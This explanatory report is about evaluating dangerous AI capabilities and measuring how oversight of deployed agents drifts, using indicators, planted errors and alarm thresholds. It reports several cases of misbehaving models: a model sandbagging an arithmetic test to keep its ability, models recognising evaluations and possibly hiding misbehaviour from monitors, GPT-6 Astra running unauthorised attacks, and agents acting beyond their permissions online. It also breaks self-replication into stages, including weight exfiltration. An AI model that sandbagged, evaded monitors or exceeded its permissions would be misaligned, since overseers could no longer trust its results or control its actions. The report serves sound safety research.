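An evaluator can also give a model a small version of the dangerous task. For AI research, METR has used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work, costing roughly $2,500, to make the training 1 percent faster.

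METR gave six AI models the same job, starting from the contest's March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 per run for computation and operating costs. It then calculated each model's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which the model and a person would produce equal improvements. The model is better value than the person only below that budget. These horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1 percent faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, while apparent gains by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise.

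This test comes closer to recursive self-improvement than most programming tasks, because the model improves how another model is trained. It also measures cost, which matters for a threshold like Google DeepMind's. But contributors had already found most of the easy improvements, and METR's estimate of the human cost is very uncertain. Models newer than these six may also do considerably better.

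Self-replication is the other ability that evaluators test directly. RepliBench, a set of tests published in 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's weights out of a secure system, starting the copy on another computer, and keeping it running. The institute concluded that the five models it tested did not pose a credible threat of replicating themselves. They could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

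Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so for 9 families. A model that succeeds in 7 percent of attempts would meet that standard, since 1 − 0.93^10 is about 52 percent. The standard is reasonable for self-replication, because a model that can keep trying needs only one success, but it would be a poor one for a task where the first failure alerts a security team.

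Tests of the individual parts also don't show how often a model could complete the whole process. If it had an independent 50 percent chance of completing each of the four stages, it would complete all of them about 6 percent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is several generations old, so these results are a baseline but weak evidence about today's models.

Evaluators sometimes infer how close a model is to a threshold from its general ability. In November 2025 METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend, and judged the model a low-risk improvement on earlier ones for both automated AI research and rogue replication. The argument is that a model that fails most long technical tasks is unlikely to survive for long on its own. This argument worked while time horizons were short, but it gets weaker each time they double.

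### Why failing a test is weak evidence of safety

When a model passes a well-designed test, it has shown that it can do the task. When it fails, there are other possible explanations.

One is poor *elicitation*, which means failing to draw out a model's full ability in a test. A model may fail because it lacks a suitable tool or runs out of tokens. METR adjusts its set-up on practice tasks and checks whether models had enough tokens, but it can't try every set-up that a user might. Budgets also differ greatly between tests and actual research. METR allowed up to $10,000 per run in its speedrun test. At OpenAI, a tenth of researchers each used agents worth at least $23,000 a day at list prices in October. A developer that wants to know what its models could do for its own research has to test them with resources comparable to those its researchers use.

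Another explanation is that the tests are too easy or too short to measure the ability. According to Anthropic, success on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published papers, went from about 20 percent in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. Once most models pass, the test can no longer distinguish a model that is just good enough from one that is much better. METR's suite had the same problem with Mythos Preview. Its result, "at least 16 hours", is only a lower limit, but deciding that a model is still short of a threshold depends on the upper limit.

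A model could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In 2024, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test and let it find documentation saying that a high score would lead to the removal of its arithmetic ability. The model's accuracy was 34 percent, compared with 99 percent when the documentation gave it a reason to do well. The researchers had built the incentive into the test, so this doesn't show that models sandbag in ordinary evaluations. But a capability threshold creates a similar incentive if a model knows that a high score may delay its release or lead to restrictions.

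To do this selectively, a model has to recognise when it is being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of evaluations as log-perplexity falls. This awareness affects tests of behaviour as well as ability, since a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in use.

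METR was partly reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report cheating, the company would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But METR said it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. A drop in detected cheating could therefore mean that training has worked or that monitoring has stopped working, and a test before release can't show which. METR says that telling them apart would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

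Evaluators have some ways to check whether a model is failing on purpose. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol called "railfree" and access to the raw *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. A plan to fail might appear there. METR credits OpenAI with not training the model against its chain of thought, because penalising what a model writes there could teach it to hide its intentions.

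## Tracking how authority shifts to AI systems in use

A test before release shows something about what a model can do, but little about how much its users will later let it decide. That can change while the model stays the same. Users who have approved hundreds of good suggestions may approve the next one without reading it. To save time, a manager may give the system access to another database or raise its spending limit. The number of cases may also grow faster than the number of people checking them, so each case gets less attention even though nobody has relaxed the rules.

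AI companies' internal agents produce far more work than people review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, collects what the companies have disclosed about supervising these agents. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, people review about 0.0001 percent of agent activity or less. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of its agents' internal coding runs went on to further review.

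These shares mean that software, not a person, now almost always decides that a particular run was harmless, so oversight depends on how well the monitors work. They don't show that the monitoring is poor, since most of the activity is routine and software can read all of it.

### Six indicators

An operator can watch for drift with six indicators. Each of them can also move for reasons that have nothing to do with authority.

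| Indicator | What to record | Possible sign of a shift | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Share of outputs that people reject or change | Falls | The system has improved |
| Time per review | Median time from opening a case to deciding it | Falls | Cases are simpler, or the display is clearer |
| Automatic approval | Share of actions that go ahead without a request to a person | Rises | The system does more low-risk work |
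| Length of unsupervised runs | Minutes or steps between human inputs | Rises | The software is slower |
| Breadth of permissions | Data, tools and money the system can use without asking | Widens | Some permissions go unused |
| Actions outside the granted scope | Share of runs with an unauthorised action | Rises | Detection has improved |

Time per review is most informative when the operator knows how long a proper check takes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI models that write and test software, suggests comparing the median review time with the time available for the decision and tracking the length of the queue. A growing queue is an early sign that reviewers will soon have to hurry.

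The length of a run can be measured in minutes or in steps, and the two measures may show different trends because a faster model takes more steps in the same time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a study in which Pan and colleagues counted steps in deployed systems across 26 domains. They found that 68 percent of systems ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. An operator who lets an agent run for 200 steps instead of ten is letting it make many more choices between checks, even if it finishes sooner.

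### What the logs of coding agents show

Coding agents provide some of the best data on these indicators, because the software can log each action and the user's response to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions did so in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

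Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each action beforehand, so they haven't necessarily given up oversight.

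That is plausible, but an interruption isn't always oversight. In Anthropic's sample, 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input.

The effect of experience is hard to separate from differences between users. The data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later. Anyone who had completed 750 sessions by then was an unusually heavy user and may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

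The longest runs also grew longer. The 99.9th percentile of time Claude worked in a single turn rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so an operator who tracked only the typical run would have missed the change. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. After mid-January the figure fell somewhat. Possible explanations from Anthropic include that the user base doubled and that people returned from hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

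Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A manager would hope to see this pattern, but Claude judged whether each task had succeeded, so the improvement in success rate is less certain than the fall in interventions.

Anthropic also looked at customers who build their own products on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones, so human involvement was lowest where a mistake might be hardest to spot. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they did not.

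By August 2026 there was more direct evidence of habitual approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97 percent of permission requests. Most of these were probably for safe, routine commands, so the high rate is not alarming in itself. But the same users rejected 39 percent of Claude's plans, which suggests that they thought more carefully about plans than about repeated requests to run commands.

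Users were also granting broader permissions. In June, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission request, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether.

Anthropic then made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several of its plans, starting on 14 August. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Authority over routine approvals passed from users to software, this time through a single product decision rather than gradual drift. A difference between a company's automatic approval rates in July and September may therefore reflect the new default more than a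 change in its staff's trust.

### Experiments on following advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Engin and Hand write that people often keep an oversight role without real influence, and they cite experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc. The results of those experiments are more complicated than that claim suggests.

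In the first experiment, 605 people in the Netherlands saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert, and found no evidence of automation bias. A second experiment, with 904 people, gave the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and the source of the prediction made no significant difference. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor this selective pattern. The researchers suggest that a recent Dutch scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had made officials more alert.

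Police officers in the Netherlands were also selective in an experiment with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, described in *‘Just like I thought’*. They followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgement, and explanations of the recommendations had no effect on their trust.

An override rate can look reasonable even when reviewers reject only the bad advice they disagree with and accept bad advice that fits their assumptions. A welfare office could check for this by calculating the rate separately for different groups of applicants. If staff override 10 percent of refusals for one group and 2 percent for another, someone should examine a sample of refusals from both groups, since the difference may instead arise because the system makes more mistakes about the first group.

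Wrong suggestions attributed to AI can mislead even experienced doctors. In a 2023 mammography experiment, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82 and 45 percent.

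Field data from a child-protection hotline are more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied workers who used a computed risk score to help decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. A technical fault had made some scores incorrect, and workers were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval.

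One possible reason for the difference is that the hotline workers had heard the caller themselves. A developer asked to approve a command may see little except the command. If so, an operator could preserve some independent judgement by showing reviewers evidence the system didn't produce.

Formal roles don't reliably show who makes decisions. In *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development*, Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues (2026) analyzed two engineers' diaries from a chatbot project and interviews with eight AI experts. They found that people negotiated authority according to expertise, context and confidence in the system's output, and frequently went beyond their formal roles. The study is small and concerns teams that build AI applications, so it can't show how often authority passes to AI systems. Its findings are still a reason to record who made each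 decision as well as who was supposed to make it.

### Why the override rate misleads

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to assess 1,000 claims a year, and staff review every assessment. The system improves between the first year and the second.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the system | 100 | 50 |
| Assessments overridden | 120 | 30 |
| Errors caught | 80 | 20 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 30 |
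| Correct assessments overridden | 40 | 10 |
| **Override rate** | **12%** | **3%** |
| **Catch rate** | **80%** | **40%** |

The system makes half as many errors as before, but the number staff miss rose from 20 to 30 because they now catch only two in five. At the first year's catch rate, they would have missed only ten. Overrides fell by three-quarters, and a manager who sees only the override rate could easily conclude that all is well, because staff naturally correct a system less often when it makes fewer errors.

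Checking whether the overrides were justified doesn't reveal the problem either, because two-thirds of them were correct in both years (80 of 120, then 20 of 30). The decline was entirely in the cases the staff let through.

The second year was better in some respects. Staff overrode only 10 correct assessments, down from 40 in the first year. If each of those overrides introduced a new mistake, the total number of wrong decisions fell from 60 to 40. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar on human oversight, argues that good oversight in general also has to reduce the risks that human intervention creates. The office therefore has to consider which mistakes matter more, since 30 wrongful refusals may be worse than 40 slightly overgenerous payments.

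Even diligent reviewers can catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, because each check is less likely to find one and so is less worth doing. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI model reviewing drafts written by AI. The reviewer was told that looking up a figure takes 3 minutes and that a missed error wastes 10 hours (600 minutes). Checking everything takes nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so a complete check is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5 percent.

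A reviewer who followed that calculation strictly would check everything at an error rate of 5 percent and stop doing so at 4 percent. Up to four errors in every 100 drafts could then get through, instead of none. The AI reviewer checked more when told errors were more common, though not exactly as the calculation predicted. The experiment isn't direct evidence about people, but the same incentive applies to them.

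An operator can learn more from the override rate by comparing it with the system's measured error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes this comparison and argues that someone who never overrides a system known to make errors is not reviewing it, whatever the written procedure says. In the benefits office's second year, the system made 50 errors and staff overrode it only 30 times, so they must have missed at least 20 errors, even if every override was right. The comparison gives no warning in the first year, when overrides outnumbered errors. It also requires an independent estimate of the error rate, for example from a second team that reassesses a random sample of claims without seeing the system's answer.

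### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A more direct method is to plant errors. The operator creates outputs with known mistakes, mixes them into the normal work, and records how many the reviewers catch. It then removes the planted cases so that none affects a real person.

The result can also be used to estimate how many genuine errors got through. If reviewers catch a share *c* of the planted errors and *K* genuine ones, then

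missed errors ≈ K × (1/c − 1)

In the second year, the benefits office would find that staff caught 40 percent of planted errors. A senior colleague could examine the 30 overrides and confirm that 20 were justified. The formula then gives 20 × (1/0.4 − 1) = 30 missed errors, without anyone reassessing all 1,000 claims.

This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones and the office plants enough of them. If staff catch 40 of 100, the 95 percent confidence interval for the catch rate is about 31 to 50 percent. If they catch 8 of 20, it is about 22 to 61 percent, which is too wide to show a moderate decline. The insurer in the earlier example has four reviewers who together can check 240 letters a day at seven minutes each. Planting five letters a day would provide 100 in 20 working days and take 35 minutes of review a day, about 2 percent of the team's time.

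Anthropic ran a large test of this kind before it made auto mode the default. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Approving the request was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

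The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that it had allowed. Requiring both to approve a command would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943, so on these numbers, human approval adds very little to the classifier.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to favour the result. The testers knew Anthropic was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. They were also working on code that didn't belong to them, so a mistake wouldn't have hurt them. A developer whose own company's database was at risk would probably have read more carefully. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline over a session, since the stakes were equally low at the beginning.

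Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, so differences between its users and the others may have affected the result. The harm ratings also came from a model.

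Operators still need planted errors when software does the reviewing, because its catch rate also has to be measured. Apollo Research attacked the auto mode classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen it. Across all the examples, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. Apollo had kept some examples secret so that Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier to them. An operator should also keep its planted errors secret and replace them regularly, or both human and automated reviewers will learn to recognise them.

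The type of error also matters. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. An operator who plants only wrong figures could greatly overestimate how well reviewers notice a missing document. Litvak also points out that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble those in real papers.

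He didn't measure false alarms. An operator should, because a reviewer who rejected every case would catch every planted error and still be useless. The operator should also check that a rejection has an effect. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, the success of oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. If a dispatcher spots a bad suggestion after the ambulance has left, only the first two conditions are met.

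Planting errors in live emergency calls would be too dangerous, since it could delay help. A dispatch centre could instead use recordings of old calls in sessions that resemble normal shifts. Staff would know they were being tested, so the result would show what share of the errors they catch when they are most attentive. If that share were low, the centre would have a serious problem.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends planted faults both as a measurement and as a way to keep reviewers in the habit of checking. It also suggests that reviewers sometimes do the task without the system, to show that they still can, and that they record their own judgement before they see the system's recommendation, so that the team can measure how often the two differ. Recording a judgement first takes much longer than reading a recommendation and clicking "approve", so a busy team might do it for one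 case in 20.

### Actions outside the granted scope

The other indicators mostly describe authority that people give to a system, but a system can also act without authorisation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warns that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised signs of a simulation.

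OpenAI reached nearly the opposite conclusion from its own tests, saying that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both statements could be true, because a model can respect its limits more often in ordinary work and still break them more often in the situations AISI chose. How often a model breaks its limits depends on the task as well as the model, so an operator can't assume that a published figure applies to its own use.

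Rates from outside simulations are scarcer. In one cybersecurity exercise, AISI found that agents had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly half to nearly twice that. Most of the actions came from one of the several models tested, so the average does not describe any of them very well.

An operator who counts an agent's unauthorized actions should measure them against a fixed set of permissions. Suppose an office agent opens personnel files without permission 20 times in a month, and the manager responds by granting it access. The next month's count is zero, although the agent does exactly what it did before. The operator could show that the drop came from wider permissions by reporting their breadth next to the count, or by adding a second count based on the permissions the agent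 had on its first day.

The count should also include blocked attempts. An agent that tries and fails to open the files affects no one, but the attempt shows what it might do if the block were removed. Severity should be recorded separately, because one deleted database can matter more than 100 unauthorised searches.

### What records to keep, and who can see them

The indicators require an operator to keep a fairly detailed record of each decision. The record should include the system's version and recommendation, the evidence on the reviewer's screen, the times when the reviewer opened and closed the case, and the final decision. A separate log should show every change in permissions, with the date and the name of the person who approved it. Without that log, nobody can reconstruct how an agent got access to the payroll, for example.

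*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes similar records for companies that use AI in their own research. For samples of AI-generated work, a company would record whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what defects were found, when they were found, and how severe they were. Knowing when defects were found gives the company another way to estimate the catch rate. If review finds 60 defects and another 40 appear after the work is in use, reviewers caught at most 60 percent, and probably less because some defects may still be undiscovered. This takes less work than planting errors, but the company gets the estimate only after the missed defects have had time to do damage. The paper also notes that people and AI often write parts of the same output, so a company needs a way to label who wrote what.

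Usually only the operator can see the whole process. A model's developer sees the requests that reach its model, but may not know what happens to the answers. Anthropic says it can't reliably link separate requests from a business customer into one session, and that a person may review the output later in a system Anthropic can't observe. A regulator normally sees less than either, unless it has the power to demand records. Pistillo and colleagues complain that AI companies disclose information about their internal agents voluntarily and sporadically, and that each company uses its own measures.

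Detailed records create privacy risks. Those in a hospital or benefits office, for example, contain sensitive facts about patients and claimants. Anthropic used a privacy-preserving tool that groups similar interactions, so that its researchers didn't read individual conversations, and later applied a privacy-preserving analysis to about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. But in the February study, the researchers couldn't check Claude's classifications against the underlying data by hand. The tool also left out groups of activity with too few customers, so the results could miss a rare and dangerous use.

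Recording review times and catch rates for named employees is also a form of workplace surveillance, and the figures are easy to misuse. If a manager sets a minimum of five minutes per case, people can open a case and wait. Publishing results for teams instead of individuals would protect staff and reduce the incentive to game the figures, though a supervisor might still need individual results to arrange training. An operator can also delete the content of old cases and keep the totals, which are enough for comparisons with last year.

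Review is the largest expense, and a system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 percent of cases and the other 29.6 percent. In an office with 1,000 cases a week and seven minutes per review, that difference would be about 11 hours of work a week.

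### Attempts at a standard measure

Engin and Hand admit that validated measures don't yet exist. They suggest measuring autonomy by combining the proportion of decisions a system makes independently, the range of actions it can take without outside authorisation, and its capacity to modify itself. They also propose adapting a 1989 index that healthcare researchers developed to measure preferences about autonomy. That index may be of limited help, since a person's preference for autonomy differs from the autonomy a system has in practice.

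Later work offers more specific measures but no common standard. Anthropic's log study reports automatic approval per session, interruptions per turn and human involvement per action. Pistillo and colleagues calculate human review per transcript. These figures have different denominators, so nobody can compare them directly or use them to rank two companies. If an agent takes 50 actions in a session and its user approves 49 of them automatically, the automatic approval rate is 98 percent when counting actions but zero when counting sessions in which every action was approved automatically.

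Pistillo and colleagues want the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to set up a task force to quickly write a first version of a standard. Companies would then report against that standard to the government, in the safety reports that legislation calls for, or both. The proposal covers AI companies' internal research, where the authors expect handing over review and decision-making to have the most serious effects. A hospital or bank would need different measures but could use the same method of planting errors.

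Engin and Hand would measure authority, autonomy and accountability separately, each from its own components. A standard that merged all the indicators into a single index might hide changes in them. For example, if a company narrows an agent's permissions while its staff stop reading the agent's work, the two changes could cancel out in the index. Publishing the components separately, each with its denominator and the date of any change in default settings, would avoid this and let outsiders recalculate the figures when someone finds a better way to combine them.

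## Setting warning levels ahead of a threshold

Safeguards can take months to build, so a developer that starts on them only when its model crosses a threshold has to run the model without them or stop using it. To avoid this, the developer can set a *warning level* short of the threshold and begin closer testing or preparation when a model reaches that level. The distance between the warning level and the threshold is the *safety margin*. Company frameworks differ in how much margin they leave and how often they require tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

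### Deriving the safety margin

When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its first framework, it said it would test models often enough to "have notice before that threshold is reached". The notice a developer needs, or lead time, is mainly the sum of two delays. The first is the gap between tests, because a new version can pass the warning level just after one test and go undetected until the next. The second is the time needed to build the safeguards.

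Many measures of AI ability have grown by a roughly constant percentage each month, so it is convenient to describe them by their doubling time. If a quantity doubles every *d* months and the lead time is *L* months, it will double L/d times before the developer is ready. For a threshold *T*, the warning level is therefore

W = T / 2^(L/d)

Suppose a developer wants new safeguards in place before any of its models reaches a 50% time horizon of 40 hours. It tests every three months and needs five months to prepare the safeguards, so the lead time is eight months.

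| Assumed doubling time | Doublings in 8 months | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.14 | 18 hours |
| 4 months | 2 | 10 hours |
| 89 days | 2.74 | 6 hours |

All three doubling times are estimated from METR's time horizons, but over different periods. The choice of period alone changes the warning level by a factor of three.

Recent history allows a rough check of the middle row. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the 10-hour level in February 2026, seven months before GPT-6 Astra reportedly reached about 40 hours. A developer that began five months of preparation in February would have had time to finish.

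Underestimating the growth rate is more dangerous than overestimating it. A developer that expects a seven-month doubling time sets its warning at 18 hours. If horizons actually double every four months, they go from 18 hours to 40 in about 4.6 months. Up to three of those months may pass before the next test, leaving about seven weeks for five months of work. If the developer expects four months and the actual doubling time is seven, it gets 14 months' notice instead of eight and starts preparing earlier than it needed to.

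A developer can also shorten the lead time. Testing monthly would raise the warning level in the middle row from 10 hours to 14. Doing most of the preparation in advance, so that only two months of work remained, would raise it to about 17. A higher warning level means fewer alarms about models still far from the threshold.

More frequent testing looks feasible. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) estimates that developers can run mostly automated comparisons with earlier models within days. Tests of the specific skills a model would still need before it could cause serious harm take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if something unexpected turns up.

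When a quantity grows by a fixed amount instead of doubling, the warning level is the threshold minus the growth expected before new controls are in place. Suppose an operator doesn't want an agent to take more than 80 percent of its actions without asking anyone. If the share rises by three percentage points a month and new controls take four months to introduce, including the wait for the next check, the warning level is 80 − 3 × 4 = 68 percent.

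### Allowing for measurement error

The formula treats the model's time horizon as known, but METR's estimates have wide confidence intervals. A cautious developer would compare the upper end of the interval with the warning level. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4.9 hours and the upper end was 10.4, so a warning level of 10 hours would have been reached in November 2025, three months before Opus 4.6's central estimate passed it. If the ratio of the upper end to the estimate stayed the same, an estimate of 4.7 hours would trigger the warning.

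For Opus 4.6, the upper end of the interval was 60.6 hours, about five times the estimate. An interval that wide would lower the trigger to an estimate of about two hours. It also extends past the 40-hour threshold, so a developer using the cautious rule could not have ruled out that the model had already crossed it. When the measurement error is larger than the margin, the same test result can trigger the warning and leave open whether the model has crossed the threshold. Adding longer tasks to the test would then probably help more than lowering the warning level again.

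*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes building uncertainty into the rules by placing tighter controls on models that experts have spent little time trying to break. The idea borrows from banking regulation, which makes banks hold more capital against riskier loans. The scheme counts hours of testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access. An hour with full access to the model's internals counts in full, while an hour of prompting from outside counts for a fifth, so 500 hours of outside testing would count for at most 100. Mehta describes the access weights as placeholders and the scheme as a voluntary pilot.

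Hours of testing are a crude measure of certainty because testers can repeat attacks that others have tried, so Mehta suggests discounting duplicated work.

### Alarms for noisy series

Indicators for deployed systems, such as the override rate, go up and down from week to week even when nothing has changed. An operator needs a rule for deciding when a fall is large enough to investigate, and factories have long used two such rules to monitor quality.

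A *control chart* tests one value at a time. The operator calculates the mean and standard deviation from a normal period's data, and an alarm sounds when a new value is more than a set number of standard deviations, often three, from the mean.

A *cumulative sum* adds up small departures over time, which makes it better at detecting slow drift. For a rate that might fall, the running total in week *t* is

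S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + (m − k) − x(t))

where x(t) is the week's rate, *m* is the normal mean, and *k* is an allowance that keeps ordinary noise from building up. Operators often set *k* at half a standard deviation and sound the alarm when the total exceeds four or five standard deviations.

Suppose a benefits office reviews 270 assessments a week, and its weekly override rate has averaged 12 percent with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The control chart triggers an alarm when the rate falls below 6 percent. The cumulative sum adds up shortfalls from 11 percent and triggers an alarm when the total passes 10 percentage points.

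| Week | Override rate | 11% minus the rate | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 11.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 12.0% | −1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 10.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 10.0% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.5% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 9.0% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 9.5% | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 8.5% | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 8.0% | 3.0 | **11.0** |

The control chart gives no warning in the ten weeks because no single week is below 6 percent, but the cumulative sum gives one in week 10. The office still has to find out, for example by planting errors, whether its staff have become less careful or the system has improved.

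The control chart detects a sudden change faster. If the rate dropped to 4 percent overnight, the chart would trigger an alarm that week, while a running total starting at zero would reach only 7 points and need a second week. An operator can easily run both rules together because they use the same data.

Any rule that reacts sooner to a real change also produces more false alarms. The table shows the average time a rule takes to detect a lasting fall of one standard deviation, here from 12 to 10 percent. The calculations assume that the weekly rates are independent and roughly follow a bell curve.

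| Rule | Weeks between false alarms | Weeks to detect the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Control chart, 2 standard deviations | 44 | 6 |
| Control chart, 3 standard deviations | 741 | 44 |
| Cumulative sum, 4 standard deviations | About 340 | 8 |
| Cumulative sum, 5 standard deviations | About 940 | 10 |

The cumulative sum works better for detecting slow drift. Set at five standard deviations, it detects the fall about four times as fast as the usual control chart and gives slightly fewer false alarms. A control chart set at two standard deviations is even faster, but an office that applied it to six independent indicators would get a false alarm about every seven weeks. Staff who investigate that many false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

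These rules need a reasonable number of cases. If an office reviews 20 claims a week at the same override rate, the standard deviation of its weekly rate is about 7 points. Three standard deviations below the mean is then less than zero, so its control chart could never signal a fall. Such an office should combine a quarter's cases before applying the rule, although it will then detect a fall later.

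The operator should also keep the normal period fixed. If the office recalculated its mean every month from the previous three months, a slow decline would lower the mean too, and the alarm might never sound. The operator should set a new normal period only after an investigation has explained the change.

### Google's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind calls its warning levels *alert thresholds*. According to the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the company sets each one so that, if a model stays below it, Google can assume that no model developed before the next regular test will reach the corresponding Critical Capability Level (CCL).

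This rule covers the gap between tests but not the time needed to build safeguards. In the 40-hour example with a four-month doubling time, a margin for the three-month gap alone would put the warning at about 24 hours instead of 10. A model that just missed the alert at one test could be almost at the threshold by the next, with no preparation under way. To deal with this possibility, Google DeepMind said in the first version of its framework that it would pause deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests, if a model reached the evaluation thresholds before safeguards were ready. A company can manage with a smaller margin if it really will stop, but stopping would be expensive.

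In March 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered an alert for Cyber Uplift Level 1. A model reaches this threshold if it can cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks to a tenth or less of what they would cost with 2024 AI tools. Google tested the model with challenges in reconnaissance, making tools, using tools, and staying hidden. It solved 11 of 28 challenges at the level of a graduate student and 4 of 12 at the level of an experienced professional.

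Google concluded that the model had not reached the CCL, but that a revision in the next few months might. It planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. When it released a revised model in May, it repeated some of the cybersecurity tests and got similar results. For biological weapons and AI research, where the March model had not reached an alert threshold, it relied on the earlier results. An alert threshold can therefore save a good deal of testing if it is set at the right level.

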